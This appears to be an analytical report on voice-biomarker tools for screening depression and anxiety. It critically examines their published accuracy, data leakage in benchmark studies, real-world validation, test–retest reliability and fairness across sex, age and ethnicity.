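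The 71.1 percent is the value at which sensitivity and specificity are equal, averaged over PHQ-9 cut-offs of 10 and 15. The developers used the test data to find the threshold that makes them equal, so a clinic that fixes its threshold in advance would get slightly different figures. They also chose one of the intermediate models by its test results, so the test was not completely independent of the model's development. But the 71.1 percent includes everybody, whereas the first model's figures leave out the fifth of people with indeterminate results. The new model therefore probably improves on the first by more than their similar headline figures suggest.

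### Words and general distress

The developers' own experiment with cloned voices contradicts Kintsugi's notes on the released model, which describe it as working "without reliance on linguistic content". When every clone read the same passage, sensitivity and specificity fell from 70.3 percent to about 62 percent; guessing would give 50 percent. A clinic would mislead patients if it told them that their words don't affect the result.

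The remaining accuracy, an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69 on the cloned voices, is harder to interpret. Cloning may have removed some of the pauses and hesitations of depressed speech, in which case the experiment understates how much sound contributes. But a cloned voice still reveals the speaker's sex and approximate age, and because depression is more common among women and young adults, a model could do better than chance using these cues alone. Abramenko and colleagues don't report checking for this, so the result doesn't prove that the model detects signs of depression in the voice.

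The model also probably doesn't measure depression in particular, because its depression and anxiety scores are almost perfectly correlated. The two scores put a random pair of people in the same order of severity more than 98 percent of the time, compared with roughly 85 percent for the two questionnaires. The model can therefore hardly pick out someone who is anxious but not depressed, and it seems to measure general distress. That could be enough for deciding who needs a closer look, but the released software reports a separate severity category for each condition, which suggests that it can tell them apart.

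### Why thymia's figures are higher

The model in *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, from Norbury and colleagues at thymia, reached an AUC of 0.842 for depression and 0.831 for anxiety. The team used most of the study's 30,135 speakers to develop and adjust the model, so these AUCs come from 1,489 people for depression and 1,477 for anxiety. Kintsugi's final model reached 0.788 for depression and 0.781 for anxiety.

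The figures are probably higher mainly because of what people talked about. thymia's volunteers read a fable aloud and then described their mood over the past two weeks, for about a minute each. The software transcribed their answers and analysed the words as well as the sound. The reference standard for depression was mainly the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. It covers the same two weeks, so a volunteer who mentioned feeling miserable and sleeping badly would already have answered two of its questions.

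When Norbury and colleagues used only sound, the AUC for depression fell to 0.783, almost the same as Kintsugi's. It was also 0.783 when they used only words. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) supports this explanation. It compared parts of research interviews where people talked about symptoms with parts where they didn't. Text models' scores rose sharply when symptoms came up, while sound models' scores hardly changed.

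Asking people about their mood is a sensible way to get more information, but it makes the software depend more on what they are willing to disclose, which is also a weakness of questionnaires. In a survey of New York patients by Lawrence and colleagues, more than a third said that AI recording would make them more likely to censor themselves about mental health. A tool that relies on what people say would probably be less accurate for these patients.

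thymia also left out people who were hard to classify. The team counted someone as depressed only if they had a PHQ-8 total of at least 10 and also reported a mental health diagnosis. To count as not depressed, a person had to have a lower total and no diagnosis. This excluded 942 of the 2,431 people in the test set. It probably explains little of the difference from Kintsugi, though, because definitions that ignored past diagnoses still gave AUCs of 0.829 and 0.852.

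Unlike Kintsugi's model, thymia's gives a probability of illness. To check these probabilities, researchers group people by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share of the group that has the condition. The average difference, called the expected calibration error, was 0.018 for depression and 0.015 for anxiety, or less than two percentage points. About 30 percent of the people in this test had each condition, so the probabilities would be too high where depression is much rarer unless thymia adjusted them.

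A tool with a good AUC can still miss many cases. At a threshold of 50 percent, the results that Norbury and colleagues report imply a sensitivity of about 60 percent and a specificity of about 87 percent for depression. If 8.6 percent of the people screened had depression, about 31 percent of those flagged would have it, compared with 20 percent for Kintsugi's first model. But the tool would miss about four in ten people with depression and half of those with anxiety. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

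thymia's model does distinguish better between the two conditions. In the model, a person with depression has a 41 percent chance of also having anxiety. This is partly a design choice. The two conditions often occurred together in the training data, so the developers added 250 artificial observations to every combination of them, which weakened the link. The 41 percent is therefore not a pure finding about patients.

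### Near-perfect scores on small public datasets

Few university researchers have thousands of recordings, so many rely on DAIC-WOZ, a public dataset of 189 interviews with Ellie, an animated character controlled by a person in another room. *The Illusion of Detection* (Sha, Qualter and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 25 studies on detecting depression from audio and found that 20 had used DAIC-WOZ. Some papers report accuracies above 95 percent on this dataset, far higher than Kintsugi or thymia achieved with many times more data.

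One cause is speaker leakage, where the same person appears in both the training and the test data. It happens when researchers cut interviews into short clips and divide the clips between the two sets at random. Each person in DAIC-WOZ gave one interview and is labelled as depressed or not. A model that recognises someone's voice can repeat the label it learned for that person without detecting depression.

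In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates accuracy. They tested models on half of the clips from each of 38 speakers. They trained one copy of each model on 5,117 clips of other people, and a second copy on the same number of clips, 714 of which came from the other half of the test speakers' recordings. One model was right 97.65 percent of the time when its training data included the test speakers, and 58.74 percent of the time when it did not. About 70 percent of people in DAIC-WOZ are not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score higher than 58.74 percent across the whole dataset.

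The same model correctly identified which of the 38 people was speaking 91 percent of the time. When Yeh and colleagues trained it not to rely on speaker identity, its accuracy on new speakers rose only to 62 percent. The best model in their experiment reached 70 percent.

It is hard to tell how many published results have this fault, because researchers often describe their methods poorly. Sha and colleagues found leakage or a high risk of it in 12 of their 25 studies. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* (Danylenko and Unold, 2025) examined 66 papers that estimated depression severity from DAIC-WOZ. At least six had leakage, and another 16 gave too little detail to tell. Danylenko and Unold's own model, trained without leakage, did worse than giving everyone the average score.

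A model can also identify depressed participants from the interviewer's questions alone, as Burdisso and colleagues showed in *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), a paper named after the dataset. Ellie's controller chose what to ask next partly based on earlier answers, so someone who mentioned therapy could get different follow-up questions from someone who had never had any.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training some models only on the interviewer's words and others only on the participant's. It measured performance with F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. On an Italian dataset, one type of model scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, one type of model did slightly better with Ellie's words than with the participant's (0.62 compared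 with 0.59), while another did much worse (0.53 compared with 0.68).

These experiments used transcripts, so it is less certain that models that analyse sound use the same shortcut. But 28 of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold examined included the interviewer's speech. The problem also matters for any tool that analyses both sides of a phone call, since a nurse who suspects depression may ask different questions.

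Even without these faults, DAIC-WOZ is too small for precise results. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads* (2026) had 45 usable interviews in its test set, 14 of them with depressed people. Classifying one more or one fewer of those 14 correctly changes the sensitivity by seven percentage points. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 versions of a model on an extended edition of the dataset. The version that ranked first in repeated tests on the development data ranked 20th on the official test set, and the version that ranked first on the test set had ranked 41st in development.

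A careful study can still produce an accuracy figure that is too high. Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, kept speakers separate, used only the participants' voices and reached 82 percent accuracy. But their test set had only 54 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 90 percent. The 82 percent also came from the best of 15 combinations of model and features, and the other 14 scored between 64 and 72 percent. About 69 percent of the participants were not depressed, so most of these combinations were no more accurate than a program that never detects depression.

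Neither Kintsugi nor thymia had an interviewer in its recordings, and both kept training and test speakers apart. However, Abramenko and colleagues give a total of 34,457 people, while their three groups add up to 35,143, and they don't explain the extra 686. This may be a counting error, but if some of these people were in both the training and test groups, the accuracy figures would be slightly too high.

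Sha and colleagues reported the least encouraging result, using recordings made in less controlled conditions. Their data came from Bridge2AI, a dataset of 833 people recruited at specialty clinics in the United States, about 100 of whom had depression according to questionnaires such as the PHQ-9. They tested 11 speech features that had looked promising in earlier research, including speaking rate and variation in pitch. None correlated more than very weakly with depression, and the models that used them did little or no better than guessing. This is good evidence against simple tools built on a handful of such features, but weaker evidence against Kintsugi's model, which learned its features from 23,743 people and might detect patterns too faint to find with 100 depressed speakers.

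## Tests in clinics, insurers and consumer apps

The best evidence that a voice tool stays accurate outside volunteer studies comes from phone calls at Highmark Health, a US company that insures and treats patients. Karlin and colleagues ran a model from Ellipsis Health on these calls. The model's results matched those of a depression questionnaire about as well as Kintsugi's models had with volunteers. But nobody used the results to help a patient, so the study did not test the tool in actual care.

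### Calls at a US health insurer

The calls took place between 2019 and 2023. Highmark's case managers, who help members organise their care, read the PHQ-9 aloud during each call. The researchers used the PHQ-8 total as the reference standard and masked the questionnaire portion of the recording.

There were 2,007 usable calls, each with a different member. Ellipsis used 1,336 of them to adjust its model. For the other 671, it had to produce its estimates before it received the questionnaire scores, so its developers couldn't adjust the model to fit them.

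On these 671 calls, the model had an AUC of 0.81 for detecting a questionnaire total of 10 or more, and its sensitivity and specificity were both 72 percent. As in the test of Kintsugi's later model, the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. In this group, 56 percent of people scored 10 or more, so about 77 percent of the model's flags would be correct. At the national depression rate of 8.6 percent, only about 19 percent of its flags would be correct.

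The model was less good at estimating severity. Its estimates were off by 4.06 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 24, compared with about five points if everyone had been given the average score. It also tended to underestimate severe depression, which a health service would least want to miss.

Accuracy might be lower at another insurer. Ellipsis's word model analysed a transcript of both speakers, so it may have picked up clues from the questions, like some models tested on DAIC-WOZ. Because the researchers divided the calls at random, many of the 46 case managers probably appeared in both the development and the test calls. Some questionnaire answers may also have stayed in the recordings because the software sometimes confused the two speakers, which Karlin and colleagues acknowledge affected the removal of the questionnaire.

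Most of the test calls (84 percent) were with mental health case managers. A screening tool would be more useful in calls about physical illness, where staff don't routinely ask about depression. The model's estimates agreed less closely with the questionnaire in those calls, with a concordance of 0.46, compared with 0.55 in the mental health calls (1 is perfect agreement). The comparison included only 110 calls about physical illness. The paper reports an AUC of 0.81 for both kinds of call and every other subgroup of the test calls, which is hard to believe when the other measures differ.

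In 42 calls, the model and the questionnaire disagreed by at least two severity categories. Licensed therapists who knew neither result listened to these calls with the questionnaire section removed, and their ratings matched the model's about twice as often as the questionnaire's. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore reflect members understating or exaggerating their symptoms on the questionnaire. But the therapists judged the same conversation the model had analysed, so a depressed person who sounded cheerful could have misled both.

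Karlin and colleagues disclose that three of the seven authors were affiliated with Ellipsis, which also processed and analysed the calls. A foundation supported the project, but much of the data is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the results. Highmark's members had agreed to have their calls recorded "for quality and training purposes", and many may not have expected this to include a test for depression.

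### Comparison with a questionnaire

An earlier German study, *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder from Paralinguistic Speech* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024), was able to compare a voice tool with the questionnaire it might replace because its interviewers also diagnosed every patient with an older version of the SCID-5. The study used 550 phone interviews with 267 people during hospital treatment for depression or in the year after it. The researchers trained a model on the sound of the patients' voices and tested it on patients who were not in its training data.

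The speech model had a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 62 percent. The PHQ-9, which takes about five minutes, had a slightly lower sensitivity (66 percent) but a much higher specificity (80 percent). Adding speech to each of three depression scales raised the average of sensitivity and specificity by at most one percentage point.

Bauer and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical group of 100 formerly depressed patients, 30 of whom have become depressed again. They count 21 false alarms for the speech model, but their own specificity of 62 percent implies about 27, because the model would wrongly flag 38 percent of the 70 patients who are well.

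| Of 100 patients, 30 of them depressed again | Speech model | PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed patients flagged | 21 | 20 |
| Depressed patients missed | 9 | 10 |
| False alarms | 27 | 14 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 44% | 59% |

The speech model would find one more depressed patient than the PHQ-9 but raise 13 more false alarms.

This was a difficult test because every participant had recently had depression. The model had to distinguish people who were still ill from people who had recovered, and the Hong Kong study found that patients in remission still articulated slowly. The PHQ-9 also did badly, with a sensitivity far below the 88 percent that Mazur and colleagues reported for it. A model trained on many more recordings might do better. But the recordings were of interviews about depression symptoms, which may have made the task easier than analysing everyday speech.

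Recording conditions can also make a large difference. Bauer and colleagues cite a study in which the same method reached 91 percent on laboratory recordings and 72 percent on recordings from everyday settings.

Few researchers have tested their models outside the laboratory. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 evaluations that compared sound-only models with a clinician's assessment. Only three took place in a working clinic or the community, and 12 tested a model on data collected independently of its training data. None applied a finished model to new patients as they arrived, before anyone knew their diagnosis, which is how a clinic would use it. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, a study of pregnant people in the United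 States, likewise calls the question of whether voice biomarkers work across clinical settings "largely untested".

### Four weeks with Sonde's app

Sonde Health developed a journaling app and tested it with 104 outpatients of a mental health clinic in Pittsburgh. *Validating the efficacy and value proposition of mental fitness vocal biomarkers* (Larsen, Murton and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The lead author works at Sonde.

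Sonde's app averages eight features of a 30-second recording, including pitch variability, speech rate and pause length, into a score from 0 to 100. It labels scores of 80 or more "Excellent", 70 to 79 "Good" and anything lower "Pay Attention". The company named the score "Mental Fitness" to signal that it isn't medical, a distinction that also matters to regulators.

At the start and end of the four weeks, participants filled in the M3 Checklist, a 27-question form covering depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and bipolar disorder. The researchers compared each of 177 completed forms with the recording closest in time, and then with a weighted average of all recordings from the two weeks before and after the form was completed.

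| App's label | Moderate or severe symptoms, closest recording | Moderate or severe symptoms, average of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 26 of 51 (51%) | 13 of 34 (38%) |
| Good | 63 of 99 (64%) | 84 of 126 (67%) |
| Pay Attention | 21 of 27 (78%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |
| All | 110 of 177 (62%) | 110 of 177 (62%) |

Moderate or severe symptoms were 1.53 times as common among people who scored "Pay Attention" on a single recording as among those who scored "Excellent" (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.14). When scores were averaged across recordings, symptoms were twice as common (1.21 to 3.30). The score therefore contains some information about mental health. The link was clear for depression, but the difference for anxiety could easily be due to chance.

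For an individual user, though, the score isn't very informative. Half of the people rated "Excellent" from a single recording had moderate or severe symptoms, so the label could falsely reassure someone who needs help. Most people were rated "Good", and they were about as likely to have such symptoms as the whole group. Averaging the recordings put even more people in this middle category. The average also included recordings made after the questionnaire, which the app wouldn't have for someone who wanted a result that day.

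The most impressive result came from people who used the app five or six times a week, among whom moderate or severe symptoms were 8.5 times as common with "Pay Attention" as with "Excellent". However, the confidence interval runs from 2.31 to 31.25. Larsen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to having more recordings to average. This is plausible, because the ratio for the same people fell to 2.5 when the researchers used only the closest recording. But frequent users were also older and tended to have milder symptoms, so it isn't clear that the app would work as well for others if they used it more.

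Participants received $15 for each week they used the app at least four times, and could earn $160 in total. Despite the payments, 30 percent had stopped using it by the fourth week. Two-thirds of those who answered the final survey found the scores helpful for understanding how they were doing, but some doubted them because the scores didn't match how they felt.

### Would the same person get the same score twice?

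People who check their voice every day need to know whether a change in their score reflects a change in their health. Test–retest reliability measures how similar a person's results are when they take a test twice and nothing important has changed in between. Researchers often express it as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if each person's two scores are identical and about 0 if they are no more alike than scores from two different people.

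Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023), in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress*, evaluated StressWaves, a free test on the website of the health insurer Cigna. Users choose a question and talk for at least a minute, and the software rates their stress as low, moderate or high. Cigna described the test as "clinical-grade" and encouraged people to retake it regularly. The researchers, at Arizona State University, knew of no published evidence that it worked.

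Sixty people took the test twice within ten minutes, in a quiet room with the same headset. The researchers expected a clinical-grade test to reach an intraclass correlation of 0.75 and would have accepted 0.5. The result was −0.106, which is not distinguishable from zero, so a person's first score did not predict their second. Given the spread of scores in the study, one person's two results would typically have differed by about seven points on a 40-point scale.

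Nearly everyone answered a different question the second time, which might explain some of the variation. But Cigna's users could also choose any question, and their results described "day-to-day" stress, which can't change much in ten minutes. Yawer and colleagues also compared the scores with the Perceived Stress Scale, an established questionnaire, and found a correlation of 0.20, small enough to be due to chance.

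A test must be reliable to be accurate, but reliability isn't enough. Software that responded only to a speaker's sex and accent would give very consistent scores without detecting any stress. A developer therefore needs to show that the score stays stable while a person's health is stable and changes when their health does.

The other tests in real settings provide little evidence of either. Karlin and colleagues had only one call from each member. Larsen and colleagues collected about 13 recordings per person but don't report a test–retest figure, and they acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a change in one user's score was clinically meaningful. The app still kept a history of scores, which some participants used to look for patterns in their mental health.

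### What Canary Speech tells consumers

In April 2026, Canary Speech, a company in Utah, launched a free 45-second check-in for signs of stress, anxiety and depression. Its announcement (Canary Speech, 2026) gives no accuracy figures and cites no study of the tool. It says voice analysis doesn't replace a clinical diagnosis but can prompt consumers to seek further evaluation. It also calls the check-in "private" without explaining what happens to the recording.

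Canary Speech has stricter instructions for its clinical product. In the CHAI registry, it tells clinicians to obtain consent, use a quiet room, keep the microphone within three feet of the patient and interpret the result themselves. A person using the consumer check-in at home has no clinician to do this. The registry entry's "Regulatory Approval" section lists compliance with a US health privacy law and several security and management certificates, none of which shows that the software can detect depression.

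In an undated flyer, Canary Speech reports 70 percent sensitivity and 54 percent specificity for an anxiety model. If ten people in 100 had an anxiety disorder, the model would correctly flag seven of them and wrongly flag about 41 others. The flyer describes a 20-second recording, so the 2026 check-in may use a different model, and consumers can't tell from the announcement whether it is more accurate.

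*The Future of Healthcare is Sounding Different*, on Canary Speech's website, mentions a much higher figure, 96 percent accuracy, but this is for detecting Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that affects movement. The company's chief executive co-wrote a white paper on anxiety and depression in January 2026. The summary in BioUtah's *Behavioral Health Assessment Using Vocal Biomarkers* (2026) calls voice analysis an "effective first step" but gives no figures. Canary Speech promised "evidence-based validation" when it joined CHAI. The simplest way to keep that promise would be to publish the check-in's sensitivity, specificity and test–retest reliability next to the button that starts the recording.

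### Does screening lead to better health?

There appears to be no randomised trial or outcome study from 2025 or 2026 showing that voice screening leads to more treatment or better health. Companies have offered weaker evidence. *Vocal Biomarkers* (O'Connell, 2026), an article by Canary's chief executive, describes a new mother who seemed happy at a check-up while the software gave her its highest depression score. Even if the software was right about her, one case can't show how many other mothers it would wrongly flag, or whether being flagged would help them.

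Sonde's study comes closest to providing outcome data. Among the 81 people who completed it, the share with moderate or severe symptoms fell from 65 to 53 percent, and about 40 percent of participants said they changed their behaviour because of the app. But all participants were patients at a mental health clinic, and the study had no comparison group without the app. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the clinic's treatment may explain the improvement. People with worse symptoms were also more likely to drop out.

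Studies now in preparation won't settle the matter either. Michael Aratow of Ellipsis, who co-wrote the paper by Karlin and colleagues, also co-wrote a 2026 plan to test an AI monitoring tool with family caregivers of people with cancer. The trial will examine whether the tool is practical and acceptable, but it has no control group. The Spanish hospital study by Zabalza-Zudaire and colleagues concerns diagnosis and monitoring, not whether patients do better when doctors have a voice score.

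An accurate tool can fail to help because the people it flags still need assessment and treatment. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with a tool as accurate as Ellipsis's, and 86 of them have depression. The tool would correctly flag about 62 of them. Karlin and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of people with depression in rich countries are undiagnosed, so perhaps 31 of the 62 would be newly identified. To benefit, they would have to agree to an assessment, find a therapist or doctor with time for them, and respond to treatment. The clinic would also have to follow up about 256 false alarms, which could delay care for people who are already waiting.

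The benefit also depends on what staff would have done without the tool. Highmark's case managers were already asking the PHQ-9 questions, so they might have learned little new from a voice score. It could still have saved time, since the questionnaire took up nearly 20 percent of the calls. Whether members would have been better off depends on how the case managers used that time and how many people with depression the software missed.

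A randomised trial could measure all of this. Some clinics would use the voice tool and others the PHQ-9, and researchers would record how many patients started treatment and how patients felt six months later. A third group with no routine screening would show whether either method is better than leaving doctors to notice depression themselves.

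## Accuracy by sex, age, race and language

A tool that works well on average can still fail particular groups. In Kintsugi's own test, its first model flagged 74 percent of depressed women but only 59 percent of depressed men. The overall sensitivity, 71.3 percent, was close to the figure for women because most of the volunteers were women.

Mazur and colleagues measured the model's accuracy separately for each demographic group. As before, "depressed" means a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more, and the figures leave out people with indeterminate results. The last column adds sensitivity and specificity, which would total 100 for a tool that guesses and 200 for a perfect tool.

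| Group | Sensitivity, % (95% interval) | Specificity, % (95% interval) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.3 (69.0–73.5) | 73.5 (71.5–75.5) | 144.8 |
| Women | 74.0 (71.4–76.5) | 68.9 (66.2–71.4) | 142.9 |
| Men | 59.3 (54.0–64.4) | 83.9 (80.8–86.7) | 143.2 |
| Under 60 | 71.9 (69.5–74.2) | 71.8 (69.6–73.9) | 143.7 |
| 60 and over | 63.4 (54.3–71.9) | 86.8 (81.6–91.0) | 150.2 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4 (60.7–73.7) | 77.5 (72.8–81.8) | 144.9 |
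| Black or African American | 72.4 (64.0–79.8) | 75.9 (69.3–81.7) | 148.3 |
| Hispanic or Latine | 80.3 (72.6–86.6) | 68.6 (60.1–76.3) | 148.9 |
| White | 70.7 (67.7–73.5) | 72.8 (70.0–75.4) | 143.5 |

The difference between the sexes is far too large to be due to chance. The result for men, 59.3 percent, is just below the 60 to 90 percent range that Mazur and colleagues give for existing depression questionnaires, though they defend it as within that range.

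As with men, the tool seems to miss more of the people aged 60 and over who are depressed, and it raises fewer false alarms about those who aren't. This is awkward for Kintsugi, which has argued that older adults especially need better screening.

The ethnic differences are harder to interpret. Sensitivity was 13 points higher for Hispanic participants than for Asian participants, which would be unlikely if the tool were equally sensitive for both. But this is the largest of the six pairwise differences between the four groups, and chance often exaggerates the largest of several differences.

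### One threshold for women and men

Sensitivity and specificity add up to almost the same total for women and men, so the model distinguishes depressed from non-depressed people about equally well in both sexes. But it tends to give men lower scores, so a single threshold flags fewer men, whether or not they are depressed. The model misses 41 percent of depressed men and 26 percent of depressed women, and it wrongly flags 16 percent of men without depression and 31 percent of women without it.

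Mazur and colleagues suggest two explanations. Only 27 percent of the people in the training data were men, so the model had less opportunity to learn how depression sounds in men. It may also have learned to treat a masculine voice as a sign of good mental health, because depression is less common in men. The second explanation fits the results better. If the model had learned less about men, it should have been worse at telling depressed men from other men, and it wasn't.

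The link between sex and depression also makes the overall accuracy look slightly better. The error breakdown in Mazur and colleagues' supplement implies that about 48 percent of the women were depressed, compared with 37 percent of the men. Giving women higher scores therefore adds a point or two to the sum for everyone, which is higher than the sum for either sex.

A clinic could correct the imbalance with a lower threshold for men. The table shows the estimated effect on 1,000 women and 1,000 men. It uses worldwide 12-month rates of major depression, 5.8 percent for women and 3.5 percent for men, from a review cited in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* (Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari, 2024). The last row is a rough calculation. It assumes that the scores of depressed and non-depressed men follow bell curves of equal width, and it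 ignores indeterminate results.

| Per 1,000 people screened | Depressed | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, shared threshold | 58 | 43 | 15 | 293 | 13% |
| Men, shared threshold | 35 | 21 | 14 | 155 | 12% |
| Men, lower threshold | 35 | 27 | 8 | 300 | 8% |

The lower threshold would find six more depressed men but produce about 145 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. If the next step is a five-minute questionnaire, 24 extra questionnaires for each additional man found seems reasonable. If it is an appointment with a psychiatrist, the clinic probably can't afford the extra appointments.

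Separate thresholds could also give two patients with identical scores different results because of their sex, which many people would consider unfair in itself. The clinic would also need a rule for patients who describe themselves as neither male nor female, and for those who prefer not to say. These two groups made up almost 3 percent of Kintsugi's validation set. If sex justifies separate thresholds, so does age. Two sexes, two age bands and four ethnic groups would require 16 thresholds, and a developer would have to set most of them using data from very few people.

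A separate threshold also can't correct errors in the questionnaire. These errors may be larger for men, if men tend to play down their symptoms. Testing this would require clinical interviews with enough men.

### Two definitions of fairness

People who disagree about thresholds often define fairness differently. One definition is equal error rates, also called equalized odds, which means the tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. Another is equal calibration, which means the same result implies the same chance of depression in every group. A tool that makes mistakes generally can't meet both definitions if depression is more common in one group than in another.

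The reason is simple arithmetic. A flag multiplies a person's odds of having depression by a fixed amount:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

If the error rates are equal, a flag multiplies the odds of depression by the same amount for both sexes. Women start with higher odds, so they also end with higher odds. If a tool had a sensitivity of 71.3 percent and a specificity of 73.5 percent for everyone, then at the worldwide rates above, a flagged woman would have a 14 percent chance of depression and a flagged man a 9 percent chance. To make these chances equal, the tool would need different error rates for women and men, unless the condition were equally common in both groups or the tool made no mistakes. The same argument applies to a tool that reports a probability, since each score changes the odds in the same way as a flag.

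Kintsugi's first model is close to equal calibration for women and men. Among the volunteers, about 69 percent of flagged women and 68 percent of flagged men were depressed, according to the error counts in the supplement, so a doctor could read a flag the same way for either sex. But depressed men were 15 percentage points less likely to be flagged than depressed women. Someone could accurately cite the first comparison to defend the model or the second to criticize it.

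For screening, the difference in sensitivity seems the more serious problem, because a doctor gets no flag to interpret when the tool misses a case. When a flag does appear, a doctor who knows that depression is less common in men can take that into account.

### The same conflict in thymia's model

In *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, Norbury and colleagues compared results across seven characteristics, including sex, age, race, accent and the device people used. The AUC was at least 0.80 in every group. For depression, it was 0.838 for women and 0.828 for men, close to the overall 0.842. The results within each sex are good evidence that the model detects more than a speaker's sex, since sex can't help it rank one woman against another.

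Error rates differed between groups much more than AUCs did. Norbury and colleagues measured this with the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in sensitivity and one in the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. Between the sexes, it was 0.111 for depression and 0.251 for anxiety. For anxiety, the model's sensitivity was 25 percentage points lower for men than for women. At the threshold the team used, the model found only about half of all people with anxiety. Since about two-thirds of the people tested were women, it probably found no more than a third of the men with anxiety.

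As with Kintsugi, the shared threshold seems to explain most of the gap. The AUC for anxiety was only slightly lower for men (0.800, versus 0.825 for women), and the model's probabilities were about equally well calibrated for both sexes. Norbury and colleagues suggest calibrating the anxiety model separately for each sex, but this would probably not close the gap, because calibration matches the predicted probabilities to how common anxiety is in each group. Anxiety is less common among men, so their probabilities would stay lower and fewer would pass 50 percent. A lower threshold for men would address the gap more directly.

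The team also used a generous standard, treating differences of up to about 20 percent as acceptable, though it admitted that this is a blunt rule. Kintsugi's 15-point gap between men and women would count as fair under that rule.

On one of Norbury and colleagues' two measures of calibration, the expected calibration error, White participants and everyone else differed by 5.5 percentage points for depression and 6.1 for anxiety, the largest differences of any they tested. They describe the differences in calibration as minimal, which is true only of the other measure. Some of the difference by race is probably chance, because the expected calibration error is unreliable in small groups and only about 400 participants were not White. The team put all of these people into one group, so the results don't show whether the model works for Black people.

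### How many people a test needs

Mazur and colleagues reported results for Black participants, but their estimate of sensitivity is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 64.0 to 79.8 percent. The tool would miss more than a third of depressed Black people at the lower end of that interval and about a fifth at the upper end.

The width of the interval depends mainly on how many depressed people were in the group. For a sensitivity *s* and a margin of error *w* on either side, the number needed is approximately:

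n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ w²

Here *s* is 0.724 and *w* is about 0.079, which gives roughly 120 depressed Black participants. Narrowing the margin to plus or minus 3 points would take about 850. To include that many at the same ethnic mix and rate of depression, Kintsugi would have needed a validation set of about 31,000 people instead of 4,456. A clinic where 8.6 percent of patients are depressed would have to screen nearly 10,000 Black patients to reach 850 with depression.

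Comparing sensitivity between groups takes even more people. If a study measures sensitivity to within 3 points in each of two groups, the difference between them is uncertain by about 4.2 points. A study with about 160 depressed people in each group would usually detect a gap as large as the one between men and women in Kintsugi's study. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,300 in each.

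Developers can easily find "no significant difference" between groups by testing too few people. In Kintsugi's test, sensitivity was 1.7 points higher for Black participants than for White participants, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from six points lower to ten points higher. The results rule out much lower sensitivity for Black patients as a group, but they don't establish equal accuracy.

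Accuracy is even harder to measure for combinations of characteristics. If the balance of sexes was the same among Black volunteers as in the whole test, only about 30 were depressed Black men, and the margin of error for them would be around 18 points. The tool could miss most depressed Black men, and no one could tell from the published figures. To measure accuracy for particular groups, a developer has to recruit them deliberately. Kintsugi tried this by advertising with pictures of men and older people, but men still made up only 28 percent of the validation set.

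### How bias gets into a model

Yang and colleagues examined whether bias could come from the features of people's voices or from the questionnaire scores that a model learns from. Their first experiment used 229 recordings of public speaking by 30 people, who had also rated their own anxiety. A simple model estimated their anxiety from pitch, loudness, jitter and shimmer.

Black men's voices were on average about 2.4 semitones lower than White men's and had about 12 percent more jitter. Jitter can also rise with anxiety, so a model could mistake an ordinary difference between speakers for a symptom. But Black men reported less anxiety than White men, and Hispanic men reported more.

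| Men in the speaking experiment | Average anxiety they reported | Average anxiety the model estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 44.3 | 51.3 |
| White | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| Hispanic | 56.8 | 51.8 |

The model gave White, Black and Hispanic men nearly the same average score, which was about right for White men, too high for Black men and too low for Hispanic men. The similar averages, which can look fair, were a sign that the model had missed real differences between the groups.

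These findings are tentative because the groups were tiny. The comparison of men involved only three Black men and six White men. The researchers also tested for significance as if each recording came from a different person, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. For women, Yang and colleagues describe the differences in jitter as significant, but their own table shows otherwise.

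The second experiment was an attempt to remove bias from a depression model trained on DAIC-WOZ, the small public set of interviews. It used data from 107 participants, 31 of them depressed. Eleven of the 20 voice features most closely related to depression also differed between women and men. The top five, four of which were measures of pitch, were among the 20 features most closely related to gender. This overlap makes the bias difficult to remove, because removing information about gender can also remove information about depression.

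One method removed the features most closely related to gender. The resulting models flagged almost nobody, so they were useless for screening. The other method, adversarial learning, trained a neural network to compress the features so that they kept information about depression but made the speaker's gender hard to recover. In the best version, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 65.4 percent for women and 63.0 percent for men, and sensitivity differed by 2.4 points.

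There were only 14 depressed men and 17 depressed women, so classifying one person differently would change a group's sensitivity by six or seven points. Yang and colleagues also picked this version from 13 after seeing the results. Many of the others, including all six that combined both methods, flagged too many men. Adversarial learning may be worth trying on a large dataset, but this experiment can't establish that it makes a model fair.

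### Small studies disagree about men and women

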